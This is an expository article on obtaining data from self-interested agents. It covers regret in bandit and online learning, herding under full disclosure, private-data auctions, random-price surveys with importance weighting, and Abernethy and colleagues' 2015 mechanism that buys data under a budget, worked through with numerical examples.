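# Obtaining data from self-interested agents: buying it under a budget or disclosing only part of the history

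## Learning from data that other people control

Obtaining data from self-interested agents draws on both machine learning and economic theory. A learner needs data that depend on the decisions of other people, who have their own reasons not to supply them. One line of research offers these people money. Another offers no money but controls how much of the earlier results each person sees, so that some people try things they would otherwise have passed over. In both, the principal is the long-lived party that learns, whether a firm, a platform or an algorithm. The agents are the people, each of whom arrives once, acts in their own interest and leaves.

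### Holding data and creating data

People can control data in two quite different senses.

In the first case, the agent already holds the data point. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants to train a disease classifier on hospital patients' medical records, which are not public. Each patient has a private cost, the smallest payment they would accept for their record, which the company does not know. This cost may depend on what the record contains, since someone who has the disease may want more money for revealing it than someone who doesn't. A company that buys the cheapest records could therefore end up with data mostly from healthy people. In the paper's model, patients can lie about their cost but cannot invent a record.

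In the second case, the data point does not exist until an agent creates it. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives the example of a diner who reads earlier reviews, picks a restaurant, and leaves a new review for later diners. The standard models assume that the platform sees every choice and its outcome, so reluctance to share is not an obstacle. But each diner goes to whichever restaurant looks best on current evidence, so restaurants that look worse may never be visited or reviewed.

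The two cases differ in what the principal has to find out and in how much one observation reveals. To buy a record, the company must guess at a number that only the patient knows. A platform that wants to get a diner into an unpopular restaurant often has nothing to guess, because it can read the same reviews as the diner and work out how much worse the place looks. Once the company has a patient's record, it can check how well every candidate classifier would have done on that patient, whereas a meal at one restaurant gives no information about a meal next door. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the first kind of observation full feedback and the second bandit feedback. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. The bandit literature therefore uses "arms" for the actions an agent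 can take, which are called "options" in this subject.

Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, while exploitation means making the best immediate choice with the information at hand. A single long-lived decision maker does some of both, because it can use what it learns in later choices. An agent who arrives only once has no later choices to improve, and so is myopic and only exploits. Slivkins points out that slightly more far-sighted agents would not help much, because they would still prefer that somebody else do the exploring.

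*Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, by Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, gives a simple example of how customers can overlook the better provider. Provider A has eight good reviews and two bad ones, and provider B has one of each. The next customer picks A, and so does everyone after, for as long as A's good reviews outnumber the bad. In the model, the counts of good and bad reviews are the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown probability. B's quality is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and A's expected quality is 0.8, so the chance that B is better is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Customers may never find out if it is, because B gets no new reviews while everyone picks A.

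### Regret, and why the target is √T

Both lines of research measure performance by regret, which is the difference between the total loss incurred and the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. What counts as a choice depends on the case.

With held data, the choice is a hypothesis, meaning one candidate predictor, such as one setting of the classifier's parameters. The horizon T is the number of agents who arrive. Before patient t arrives the company commits to a hypothesis hₜ, and the loss function fₜ gives the error that any hypothesis would make on that patient's record. Then

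Regret(T) = Σ fₜ(hₜ) − min over h of Σ fₜ(h),

where both sums run over all T arrivals. The word "all" matters. Abernethy and colleagues charge the learner for its loss on every patient, including those whose records it did not buy and whose losses it therefore never sees. Otherwise a learner could look good by buying only the easy records.

In the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains why the learner is compared with hindsight. Data from an arbitrary source have no fixed distribution, so a predictor has no "expected error" to measure. We can still measure the learner's accumulated loss on the sequence that arrived against a comparator's loss on the same sequence.

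With created data, the choice is an option. Each option a has a mean reward μₐ, and agent t takes option aₜ. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, use the standard definition:

Regret(T) = T · max μₐ − Σ E[μ of option aₜ].

Here the agents themselves bear the losses. If a thousand diners each eat at a place whose mean reward is 0.1 below the best, regret is 100. When the means are drawn from a known prior distribution, researchers often also average regret over that prior and call the result Bayesian regret.

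The average loss per agent shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but not if it grows in proportion to T. The usual target is growth like √T, because good algorithms reach it when incentives aren't a problem, and no algorithm does better in the worst case.

If the mean rewards of two options differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² tries of the worse one, because the average of n noisy tries is off by roughly 1/√n. Each of those tries loses Δ on average, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. The loss also can't exceed ΔT, which is what would be lost if all T agents took the worse option. Regret is therefore about the smaller of 1/Δ and ΔT. It is largest when the two are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. Slivkins's textbook gives the exact versions. For k options, an algorithm can achieve regret of order √(kT log T), and every algorithm has regret of at least order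 √(kT) on some problem.

To reach that rate, an algorithm must adapt its exploration to the data, stopping once the evidence is good enough. An algorithm that fixes its exploration schedule in advance has regret of about T^(2/3). With a million agents, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be 1,000 for the adaptive algorithm and 10,000 for the fixed one.

The same rate holds for hypotheses, but it comes from a different trade-off. After each record, the learner adjusts its hypothesis by a step of size η. If the steps are small, the learner keeps a poor starting hypothesis for too long, which adds about 1/η of extra loss. If they are large, it overreacts to single records, which adds about η per arrival, or ηT in total. Setting η = 1/√T makes both terms √T. This calculation assumes that the learner sees every record, which a learner with a limited budget will not.

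Both definitions leave out payments, which are counted separately. Abernethy and colleagues limit the mechanism's spending to a budget B. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, keep one running total for regret and another for compensation, the money paid to persuade agents to take an option that looks worse on past results. They give an example in which each choice adds to only one of these totals. Option 1 has a true mean of 0.9 and option 2 a true mean of 0.1, but by bad luck the first twenty observations show the reverse. An agent who now takes option 2 causes regret of 0.8 and needs no payment, while one who takes option 1 causes no regret but must be paid 0.8. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) has the same two goals, that regret and total compensation each grow more slowly than T.

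There is a case for leaving payments out of the regret, since whatever the principal pays, an agent receives. But regret can then be low even when the principal pays a lot.

### An example in which nobody explores

In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) base several results on one example with two options. Option 1's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Option 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are drawn once, before anyone arrives, and are the same for everyone, so a single try reveals an option's reward.

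This removes the statistical difficulty behind √T and leaves only incentives. A planner who could give orders would send agent 1 to option 1, agent 2 to option 2, and everyone else to whichever turned out better. The better option is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. The planner therefore loses 0.2 on agent 1, who expects 0.5, and 0.3 on agent 2, who expects 0.4. Later agents add no loss, so total regret is 0.5 however many agents come.

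Now suppose there is no planner and every agent sees all earlier choices and rewards, an arrangement known as full disclosure. Agent 1 takes option 1 because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for option 2. Everyone then knows option 1's reward, r. If r is below 0.4, agent 2 tries option 2, and every agent from the third onwards picks the better option. If r is above 0.4, which has probability 0.6, agent 2 takes option 1 again. This reveals nothing new, so every later agent faces the same comparison and makes the same choice. Herding is the name for this outcome, in which the whole population settles on one option and never tests the other.

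Herding does harm only if option 2 would have paid 1, in which case each agent loses 1 − r. The expected loss per agent is therefore

0.4 × ∫ (1 − r) dr, with r running from 0.4 to 1, = 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072.

The crowd settles on the worse option with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In those cases r averages 0.7, so each agent loses 0.3 on average. The expected loss per agent is therefore 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, the same as before.

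The loss persists because later agents only repeat a choice whose outcome they already know, so they produce no new information that could correct a mistake. Each agent from the third on loses 0.072 in expectation. Agent 1's expected loss is 0.2, and agent 2, who sometimes tries option 2 and gets nothing, has an expected loss of 0.12, so total regret is 0.072T + 0.176 for any T of at least 2. Total regret under full disclosure is lower than under the planner's orders through the fourth agent and higher from the fifth on. With a million agents, it is about 72,000 under full disclosure and 0.5 under the planner's orders.

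Regret here has to be measured against whichever option is better after chance has fixed both rewards, which is worth 0.7 on average. Chakarov and colleagues print their regret formula with the maximum outside the expectation, which would compare the agents with the option that is better on average, worth only 0.5. Agents under full disclosure get 0.628 each in the long run, so their regret would be negative. The paper's statement that regret is linear when nobody explores option 2 makes sense only with the 0.7 benchmark.

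With noisy rewards, the crowd can also settle on the wrong option through bad luck. Suppose two options pay 1 or 0 with means 0.6 and 0.4, and each has been tried once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. Agents who choose the option with the higher past average then never return to the better one, because its average stays at 0 while the worse option's average can fall but never reach 0. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved the first general results on such failures in *Bandit Social Learning*, and showed that they occur across a wide range of myopic behaviour, including modest optimism or pessimism about the data.

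Real people often choose more than once, and might explore a little for their own later benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies this case, motivated partly by users who make several attempts at a task with an AI system. In its model, each agent makes a fixed number of consecutive decisions between two options, with a small penalty for each try and the option to skip. Agents do explore within their own runs, but too little to prevent Bayesian regret from growing linearly in T, for any fixed length of run.

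Full disclosure can still perform well when agents differ enough from one another. Immorlica and colleagues cite work showing this, though it also needs strong assumptions about how rewards are structured. In the example above, everyone has the same tastes, so differences between agents cannot help.

The principal can still either pay an agent to take the option that looks worse or disclose only part of the history. In the example, the payment must make up the difference between r and 0.4. With partial disclosure, an agent who has not seen r may find option 2 worth trying, and the principal can arrange this with a suitable schedule of recommendations. Of the two, only payment can also help obtain the patient's record, because hiding other people's data gives nobody a reason to share their own.

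## Buying data in a single round, 2011 to 2014

Suppose a health agency wants to know how many of 1,000 people have a certain disease. The true number is 200, or 20%. A blood test can confirm each answer, so nobody can lie about it, but people want money for taking part, and those with the disease tend to want more. To keep the arithmetic simple, let everyone's cost be either $10 or $40:

| | Cost $10 | Cost $40 | Total |
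|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Healthy | 600 | 200 | 800 |

If the agency offers everyone $10, 650 people accept. Of these, 50 are ill, so the agency's estimate is 7.7%. Surveying more people at the same price would not help, because the people who refuse differ from those who accept, a problem called selection bias. Offering $40 would bring in everyone and give the right answer, but it would cost $40,000. The agency also can't ask people for their costs and pay what they say, since anyone with a cost of $10 would say $40.

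### Auctions for private data

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010), which appeared at a conference in 2011, began the formal study of this problem. In its model, a hospital already holds each person's answer, and people sell permission to use it. The model measures the privacy they give up using differential privacy, a standard definition of privacy loss. A calculation has privacy loss ε for a person if changing that person's answer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Each person has a private cost that rises with ε.

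Ghosh and Roth proved that an accurate count needs data from nearly everyone. To get within m/4 of the true count with probability 2/3, the buyer must impose a privacy loss of at least 1/m on all but m people. If more than m people had a smaller loss, at least m/2 of them would share the same answer. Switching m/2 of those answers would move the true count by m/2. But the combined privacy loss of that group is at most 1/2, so every result would keep at least e^(−1/2), or 61%, of its old probability. The estimate would then still be within m/4 of the old count with probability at least 0.40, and so would miss the new count more often than the permitted 1/3. Random sampling does not avoid this, because everyone the buyer might pick bears some privacy loss.

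The buyer can therefore buy from the cheapest sellers, as long as it leaves out very few people. It adds half a case to its count for each person left out, plus random noise to protect privacy. If the agency in the example bought from only the 650 cheapest people, its estimate before the noise would be 50 + 175 = 225 cases. That is close to 200 only by luck, since the 350 missing people could include anywhere from 0 to 350 cases.

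The paper presents two auctions in which people do best by stating their true cost. The first has a fixed budget and buys from the largest number of people whose costs an equal split of the budget would cover. The second has a fixed accuracy target and pays every seller what the cheapest excluded person would have needed. Each is the best of its kind among truthful auctions that buy the same amount of privacy from every seller at the same price.

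A person's cost may itself reveal private information, which these auctions ignore. In Ghosh and Roth's example, Alice asks for much more to give up her privacy after visiting an oncologist. They proved that if costs have no upper limit and the auction must protect them too, no auction based on reported costs can compensate everyone and still produce a useful estimate. Any useful estimate requires some minimum privacy loss, so the buyer's total payment must rise with people's costs and therefore reveals them. A cap on costs would avoid the problem, but people above the cap would stay out and the selection bias would return. Ligett and Roth (2012), in *Take it or Leave it*, got around the result by changing how the model counts privacy costs and by making take-it-or-leave-it offers instead of holding an auction.

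### Random prices and importance weighting

*Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) uses a simpler model, in which each person has a single cost for answering. The surveyor knows how costs are distributed in the population, but not how they relate to the answers. The surveyor offers each person a randomly drawn price.

In the example, the agency could offer each person $40 with probability 1/5 and $10 otherwise. All 650 people with a cost of $10 accept either offer, along with about 70 of the 350 with a cost of $40. This gives the agency 720 records, 80 of them from ill people, so the raw share is 11.1%, which is still too low. But the agency knows that people with a cost of $40 had only a one in five chance of accepting, so it counts each of them five times. Its count of ill people is then 50 × 1 + 30 × 5 = 200, which is correct. The agency expects to pay $13,200,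 a third of what it would pay if it offered everyone $40.

This correction is called importance weighting, and it works for any relationship between costs and answers. A person whose answer is q and whose chance of accepting is A adds q/A to the total with probability A, and nothing otherwise. Their average contribution is A × q/A = q, the same as if everyone took part. The method only requires that everyone has some chance of accepting. Statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952. The weighting makes the estimate noisier. The agency expects 30 ill people from the high-cost group, but if it gets 35, its count is 25 too high.

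The buyer has to learn each seller's cost, not just whether they accepted. About 200 people get the $40 offer, and all accept. About 130 of them would also have accepted $10, so they should count once, and the other 70 should count five times. If the agency counted all 200 five times, it would estimate 24%. Without the costs, it could still get an unbiased estimate from those 200 people alone, since they are a random sample of the population, but it would have to discard the other 520 records it had paid for.

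Roth and Schoenebeck have people state their cost before the surveyor draws the price. The stated cost affects only whether a sale takes place, not the price, so people who overstate it may miss an offer they would have liked, and those who understate it may have to sell at a loss. Abernethy and colleagues, whose later mechanism also needs the costs, point out that sellers could state them after accepting an offer. A false figure would then neither gain nor lose them anything, so this version relies on their honesty.

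More elaborate payment schemes would not do better. In any scheme where people do best by stating their true costs, the chance of buying a person's data has to fall as their stated cost rises. Roth and Schoenebeck show that a surveyor can match those chances, with the same expected payments, by choosing how often to offer each price.

### The best price distribution for a given budget

The surveyor still has to decide how often to offer each price. Let A(c) be the probability that a person with cost c gets an offer they accept. In the worst case, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to the average of 1/A(c), so small probabilities increase it sharply.

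Large probabilities cost money, and they cost more than c. To buy more often from people with cost c, the surveyor must make high offers more often, and people with lower costs will receive those offers too. Economists add this overpayment to the cost itself and call the sum the virtual cost:

v(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the share of people whose cost is at most c, and f(c) is the density of costs at c. Expected spending per person is the average of v(c)A(c). The surveyor therefore minimises the average of 1/A(c) + λv(c)A(c), where the budget determines the constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to A(c) to zero gives

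A(c) = 1/√(λv(c)),

with a maximum of 1. If costs are spread evenly between $0 and $40, for example, v(c) is 2c. As long as neither probability hits the maximum, the surveyor buys from a person with a cost of $40 half as often as from a person with a cost of $10. For some cost distributions the formula would have A(c) rise with cost, which would reward lying, and Roth and Schoenebeck flatten it there.

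This solution minimises an upper bound on the worst-case variance rather than the variance itself. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, later found the exact optimum, which treats everyone below a certain cost alike and applies the square-root rule only above it. In their example, a health administration wants to know a population's average weight and can spend $7 per person. Half the people have a cost of $0, a quarter $4 and a quarter $8. The best plan is to put a scale in a public place and let people choose between being weighed for $7.20 and a 4/5 chance of being weighed for $8. Those with a cost of $8 take the second option, and the others take the first. Nobody has to state a cost, because the surveyor can tell from the option a person picks how heavily to count their record.

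### Paying more for informative subjects

In a survey of this kind every answer is equally useful. Horel, Ioannidis and Muthukrishnan (2013), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Experimental Design*, study a case where some people's data are worth more than others'. An experimenter knows each subject's features, such as age and weight, and wants to use linear regression to learn how they predict a measurement, such as a blood count. The value of a set of subjects S is

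V(S) = log det(I + Σ xxᵀ),

where x is a subject's list of features, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over S. This measures how much the experiment would reduce uncertainty about the regression coefficients. Subjects who resemble each other add less. With two features, a first subject with x = (1, 0) is worth ln 2, or 0.69. A second subject with the same features adds only 0.41, while one with x = (0, 1) adds another 0.69.

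Subjects can lie about their costs but not about their features or measurements, and total payments must never exceed the budget. Horel and colleagues show that subjects can sometimes gain by lying under the natural method, which keeps adding whichever subject offers the most value per dollar. Their own mechanism first estimates how much value the budget could buy without the single most informative subject. Depending on that estimate, it either buys from that subject alone or adds subjects by value per dollar. It pays each seller the highest cost they could have stated and still made the sale.

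The mechanism guarantees about 1/13 of the value of the best affordable set, and nobody can gain by misstating their cost by more than a small amount that the experimenter fixes in advance. No fully truthful mechanism that keeps to the budget can guarantee half of that value, but 1/13 is weak even for a worst-case guarantee. The mechanism also doesn't correct for selection bias, because the experimenter fits the regression without importance weights. If people with unusually high blood counts for their age and weight also want more money, the coefficients will be wrong.

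### Learning what workers will accept

Roth and Schoenebeck assume that the surveyor knows the distribution of costs, and they leave open what to do otherwise. Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, learn the distribution from workers' responses. Their buyer has a budget for small online tasks of equal value. Workers arrive one at a time, and the buyer offers each a price and sees only whether the worker accepts.

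Suppose there are 10,000 workers with costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the budget is $400. At a price of $0.10, 1,000 workers accept and $300 is left over. At $0.40, 4,000 would accept, but the money runs out after 1,000. The best single price is $0.20, at which 2,000 accept and use up the whole budget. Regret here is how many fewer than 2,000 tasks the buyer gets done.

Singla and Krause's algorithm, BP-UCB, treats each price on a list as an arm in a bandit problem. For each price, it tracks the share of workers who have accepted and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. The price's score is the smaller of this total and the share of all workers the algorithm could afford to pay at that price. BP-UCB then offers the price with the highest score.

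They split the regret into separate parts for offers that are too low and too high. In the example, the best price is $0.20. Each offer of $0.10 loses 0.1 tasks on average, because 10% of workers accept it and 20% would accept $0.20. Each offer of $0.40 costs $0.16 on average, compared with $0.04 for an offer of $0.20, and the extra $0.12 would have paid for 0.6 tasks at $0.20 each. There is also some loss if the best price is not on the list.

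Singla and Krause's bound does not support their conclusion that regret grows only logarithmically with the budget B if the steps between prices shrink like (ln B)/B. Steps that small require roughly B/ln B prices, and the bound adds a term for each price. A shorter list of prices adds fewer terms but increases the loss from missing the best price.

To get realistic costs, they surveyed 1,200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The survey asked what monthly payment people would want for joining a hypothetical scheme that put banner ads on their social network page. About 72% were willing to join, and they asked for a median of $25 and a mean of $71. People who spent more time on the network asked for somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22), so a buyer who paid a low flat price for usage data would probably underestimate average usage.

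Singla and Krause then ran simulations with costs drawn from the requests between $10 and $100. BP-UCB completed over 180% more tasks than the leading earlier posted-price method, whose settings they had tuned by hand because the recommended ones did not work in practice. The costs were hypothetical, since every worker got the same fixed payment for the survey and nobody had to sell at the price they named. The simulations therefore test BP-UCB on a plausible spread of costs, but not on real workers' decisions to accept or refuse its offers.

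### Prices that ignore what the buyer has learned

BP-UCB adjusts its prices only in response to acceptances and refusals, because every task has the same value. Roth and Schoenebeck's surveyor draws each price from the same distribution, regardless of how many answers have come in. Horel and colleagues base prices on the information each subject would provide, but they choose all their subjects before taking the first measurement.

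This is wasteful for a company training a disease classifier. After a few hundred records, the classifier may already be right about most healthy patients, and one more record like theirs would hardly change it. The company would do better to offer little for such records and more for the kind the classifier still gets wrong, as the 2015 mechanism of Abernethy and colleagues does.

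## How the 2015 mechanism prices data while it learns

Before each patient arrives, the company in Abernethy and colleagues' mechanism calculates how much each possible record would change its current classifier. It tends to offer more for the records that would change the classifier most.

*Acquiring and Aggregating Information from Strategic Sources* (Waggoner, 2016), a thesis by one of the mechanism's four designers, gives a simple example. Each record shows a patient's blood pressure and whether they have had a stroke. A hypothesis is a threshold, and the company predicts a stroke for anyone whose reading is above it. Suppose the threshold is 130, and a patient with a reading of 140 has not had a stroke. The prediction was wrong, so the learning algorithm moves the threshold a tenth of the way towards 140, to 131. A stroke-free patient with a reading of 180 would move it to 135, and a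 correctly classified patient would not move it.

Waggoner uses random prices instead of a sharp cutoff, so that less useful records have a smaller chance of a sale rather than none. If the company refused to buy any record within 10 points of the threshold because such records would hardly move it, the company would never find out if it was misclassifying a large number of patients with readings of 121.

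### What happens when a patient arrives

The principal has a budget B and expects T agents. For each agent t, the following happens:

1. The principal posts its current hypothesis hₜ and a price for every possible record.
2. Agent t arrives with a record and a private cost cₜ, and looks up the price for that record.
3. If the price is at least cₜ, the agent sells. The principal pays the posted price and learns both the record and the cost. Otherwise it pays nothing and learns nothing, not even which price the agent turned down.
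4. The principal incurs the loss fₜ(hₜ), whether or not it bought the record.

The company in the example only wants a good final classifier. Abernethy and colleagues introduce this running loss for the analysis, and later convert a bound on it into a guarantee about that classifier.

The model assumes very little about costs. They lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most anyone could want, but a patient's cost can depend on their record in any way. Unlike Roth and Schoenebeck's surveyor, the company doesn't need to know how costs are distributed.

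It makes stronger assumptions about behaviour, namely that agents accept any price that covers their cost and can't invent or alter a record. The second assumption matters more here than in a survey that pays the same for every answer, because when prices depend on the record, a patient could gain by passing off an uninteresting record as a more valuable one.

The principal must also learn the cost of everyone who sells. Finally, the budget limits only expected spending. For any sequence of records and costs, the principal must spend at most B on average over its random prices, but a run of high prices can push the actual total above B.

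The loss must meet two technical conditions. It must be convex, which means that the loss at the average of several hypotheses is never more than the average of their losses. The losses of any two hypotheses must also differ by no more than the distance between the hypotheses.

### Learning in small steps

A natural way to learn from past records is to pick the hypothesis with the lowest total loss on them, a rule known as follow-the-leader. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) warns that this rule's choices can change sharply from one round to the next. For example, let a hypothesis be a number h between −1 and 1. The first loss is 0.5h, and later losses alternate between −h and h. After the first round, −1 has the lowest total, so the algorithm picks it and loses 1. Then 1 has the lowest total, so the algorithm picks that and loses 1 again. It keeps losing 1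 in every round, although h = 0 would have lost nothing.

Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, the family of algorithms that Abernethy and colleagues use, avoids this by adding a penalty. After round t, it picks

hₜ₊₁ = the h that minimises f₁(h) + … + fₜ(h) + G(h)/η.

The function G, called the regularizer, is shaped like a bowl, so hypotheses far from its lowest point pay a larger penalty. The learning rate η controls how much the penalty counts. In the example above, with G(h) = h²/2 and η = 0.1, the algorithm moves only between −0.05 and 0.05, and it loses 0.05 per round instead of 1. (The 2015 paper prints the penalty as ηG(h), which does not fit its own regret bound. Waggoner prints G(h)/η.)

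Different regularizers produce different well-known algorithms. If G is half the squared distance from a starting point, and the algorithm replaces each loss with a straight-line approximation, the result is gradient descent:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − η∇fₜ(hₜ),

where the gradient ∇fₜ(hₜ) is the slope of the loss at the current hypothesis. The threshold algorithm in the blood pressure example is of this kind. Another choice of G gives multiplicative weights, which spreads its trust over several candidate predictors and shrinks each one's share according to its losses.

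The size of the gradient is the data value, g. It measures how sensitive the loss on this record is to a small change in the hypothesis and, with gradient descent, determines how far the record would move the hypothesis. In the blood pressure example, let the loss be half the squared distance between reading and threshold if the prediction is wrong, and zero if it is right. Then g is the distance for a misclassified patient and zero for anyone else. If readings and thresholds all lie between 100 and 200, and one unit of distance is 100 points, g is never more than 1. The stroke-free patient with a reading of 180 has g = 0.5 when the threshold is 130, but would have g = 0.2 if it were 160.

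For an algorithm that sees every record, regret is at most

β/η + 2η Σ g²,

where β is the largest value of G and the sum runs over all arrivals. The proof first imagines an algorithm that could adjust to each record before making its prediction for that record. The penalty is the only thing that holds it back, so its regret is at most β/η.

The real algorithm uses hₜ on record t and only then updates to hₜ₊₁, so it loses an extra x = fₜ(hₜ) − fₜ(hₜ₊₁). This is at most g times the distance between the two hypotheses. The penalty limits that distance to at most √(2ηx), because the algorithm makes a large move only if this reduces its loss by enough. Combining the two bounds gives x ≤ g√(2ηx), and so x ≤ 2ηg².

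### Learning from only some of the records

When the company buys a record that it had a chance q of buying, it gives the algorithm the loss fₜ/q instead of fₜ. When it doesn't buy, it gives the algorithm a loss of zero for every hypothesis. This is the same importance weighting as in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey. It makes the algorithm's input correct on average and requires no changes to the algorithm. The weighting still works when prices depend on earlier purchases, because the company sets the odds for each patient before it draws the price.

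The weighting does make the input noisier. A record with weight 1/q has a gradient of size g/q, so it adds g²/q² to the sum in the regret bound. It does so with probability q, which makes its average contribution g²/q. The bound becomes

expected regret ≤ β/η + 2η E[Σ g²/q].

Cutting the chance of buying a record from 1 to 1/4 therefore quadruples the record's average contribution. The increase matters little if g is small. The sum includes the records the company fails to buy, so the bound covers the loss on every patient.

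### How often to buy each record

The company wants to choose the purchase probabilities that make Σ g²/q as small as possible within its budget. Abernethy and colleagues first solve an easier problem, in which the company knows each cost and pays exactly that amount. Expected spending is then Σ qc, so the company minimises

Σ (g²/q + λqc),

where the budget determines the constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives g²/q² = λc. Since q can't be more than 1, the rule is

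q = min(1, g/(κ√c)),

with κ = √λ. Doubling a record's value doubles the chance of buying it, and quadrupling its cost halves that chance. The constant κ is the price scale, and a larger κ means that the company buys less of everything.

If no probability reaches 1, expected spending under this rule is Σ g√c/κ, which equals the budget B when κ = Σ g√c/B. Abernethy and colleagues write γ for the average of g√c over all T arrivals and call it the monetary difficulty of the problem, so κ = γT/B.

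Suppose there are 200 patients, each with a cost of 0.25. Half of the records have a value of 0.8 and half have a value of 0.2, and the company's budget is 10, enough for 40 records at cost. If the company ignored the values and bought every record with probability 0.2, Σ g²/q would be 340. The rule gives κ = 5, so the company buys the higher-value records with probability 0.32 and the others with probability 0.08. It still expects to buy 40 records, but the sum falls to 250. If it spent the whole budget on 40 higher-value records, the bound would be infinite and give no guarantee, because g²/q is infinite when q is zero and g is not.

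The rule sets q to zero when g is zero. A convex loss with zero slope is at its minimum, so no other hypothesis could do better on that record, and missing it adds nothing to the company's regret.

### One random price for every possible cost

In the real problem, the company can't calculate q before a sale because it doesn't know c. But it doesn't have to. An agent with cost c sells whenever the price is at least c, so the company only needs to draw its price from a distribution in which

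Pr(price ≥ c) = min(1, g/(κ√c))

for every c between 0 and 1. Then each agent's own decision produces the right purchase probability for their cost. A single distribution can do this for all costs at once because the rule never gives a higher probability to a higher cost.

The lowest price in this distribution is g²/κ². Between that and 1, the density at price x is g/(2κx^(3/2)), so lower prices are more likely within this range. The price is exactly 1 with the remaining probability, g/κ, since no agent needs more. If g is larger than κ, the price is always 1. To set a price, the company can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and offer the smaller of (g/(κu))² and 1.

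One draw of u prices every possible record. Suppose the threshold is 130, κ is 2 and the draw is u = 0.5. A stroke-free patient with a reading of 180 sees a price of 0.25. One with a reading of 155 has half the data value and sees a quarter of that price, 0.0625. A correctly classified patient sees a price of zero.

For the record with g = 0.5, the lowest price is 0.5²/2² = 0.0625, and the price is 1 a quarter of the time. What happens then depends on the patient's cost:

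| Cost | Chance of purchase | Weight | Average payment per arrival | Average payment if the company could pay just the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights make up for the different chances of purchase. With a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this record moves the threshold up by 5 points, from 130 to 135. If the patient's cost is 0.25, the company buys the record half the time and moves the threshold by 10 points when it does. If the cost is 1, it buys a quarter of the time and moves the threshold by 20 points. The average move is 5 points in every case, so patients with high costs have as much influence as those with low costs.

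This requires some chance of offering a price of 1. In one of Waggoner's cases, 99% of a city's people have not had a stroke and would give their records away, while the other 1% have had one and want a price of 1. The average cost is only 0.01, but a company that offered everyone 0.1 would never buy a stroke patient's record. With random prices, it buys the record of a misclassified stroke patient with probability g/κ and gives it a weight of κ/g.

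### Setting the price scale

In the last two columns of the table, the company pays far more than the cost for cheap records. A patient with a cost of 0.04 always sells, and receives more than ten times that amount on average. For any cost above the lowest price, the average payment per arrival is

(g/κ)(2 − √c),

compared with (g/κ)√c if the company could pay just the cost. Abernethy and colleagues keep the same purchase rule and choose a larger κ to stay within the budget. With the 200 patients in the earlier example, κ has to rise from 5 to 15. The company then expects to buy about 13 records for its budget of 10, instead of 40.

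The rule minimises the regret bound only when the company pays the cost. Abernethy and colleagues do not show that it also does so when the company pays its posted prices, and they suggest that a different price distribution might do better. The best rule would depend on how costs are distributed. For cases where the company knows this distribution, they propose combining their approach with Roth and Schoenebeck's.

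The company also has to choose κ before it knows the records or the costs. A cautious choice is κ = 2T/B. Since g is at most 1, the average payment per arrival can't exceed 2/κ, so expected spending stays within B for any records and costs. But this choice often underspends. In the example it gives κ = 40, and the company would leave most of its budget unspent. With a rough estimate of the average data value, it could choose a smaller κ. It also needs a rough estimate of Σ g²/q to set the learning rate. With suitable choices of κ and the learning rate, regret grows no faster than T/√B, or √T if that is larger.

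The mechanism can also adjust κ as it runs. In the conference version, Abernethy and colleagues suggest setting κ to the current estimate of γ times the number of agents still to come, divided by the money left. (The full version squares the estimate of γ, which doesn't match the formula κ = γT/B.) They report that adjusting κ worked well in simulations, but their regret guarantees are for a κ chosen in advance.

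This adjustment uses the formula for a company that pays only the cost, so it spends too quickly at first. In the example with 200 patients, the company would pay three times as much per arrival as the formula allows for. Even with a perfect estimate of γ, it would spend about seven-eighths of its budget on the first half of the patients. It would not run out, because κ rises as the money shrinks. Spending so much early may suit a classifier that learns most from its early records, but it would be a problem if the important patients arrived late.

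### From many hypotheses to one classifier

By the end, the company has used T hypotheses, one for each arrival. Its final classifier is their average,

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T.

This step requires an assumption that the regret bound does not, which is that the records are independent draws from one population. The company chose hₜ before patient t arrived, so that patient's record is a fair test of it. The average of hₜ's losses on such tests is therefore a good guide to how the hypotheses would do on new patients. Because the loss is convex, the averaged hypothesis does at least as well on new patients as the hypotheses do on average. The result is

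expected loss of h̄ on a new patient ≤ expected loss of the best hypothesis + expected regret/T.

For example, if expected regret over 10,000 patients is 200, the final classifier's expected loss on a new patient is at most 0.02 above the best possible.

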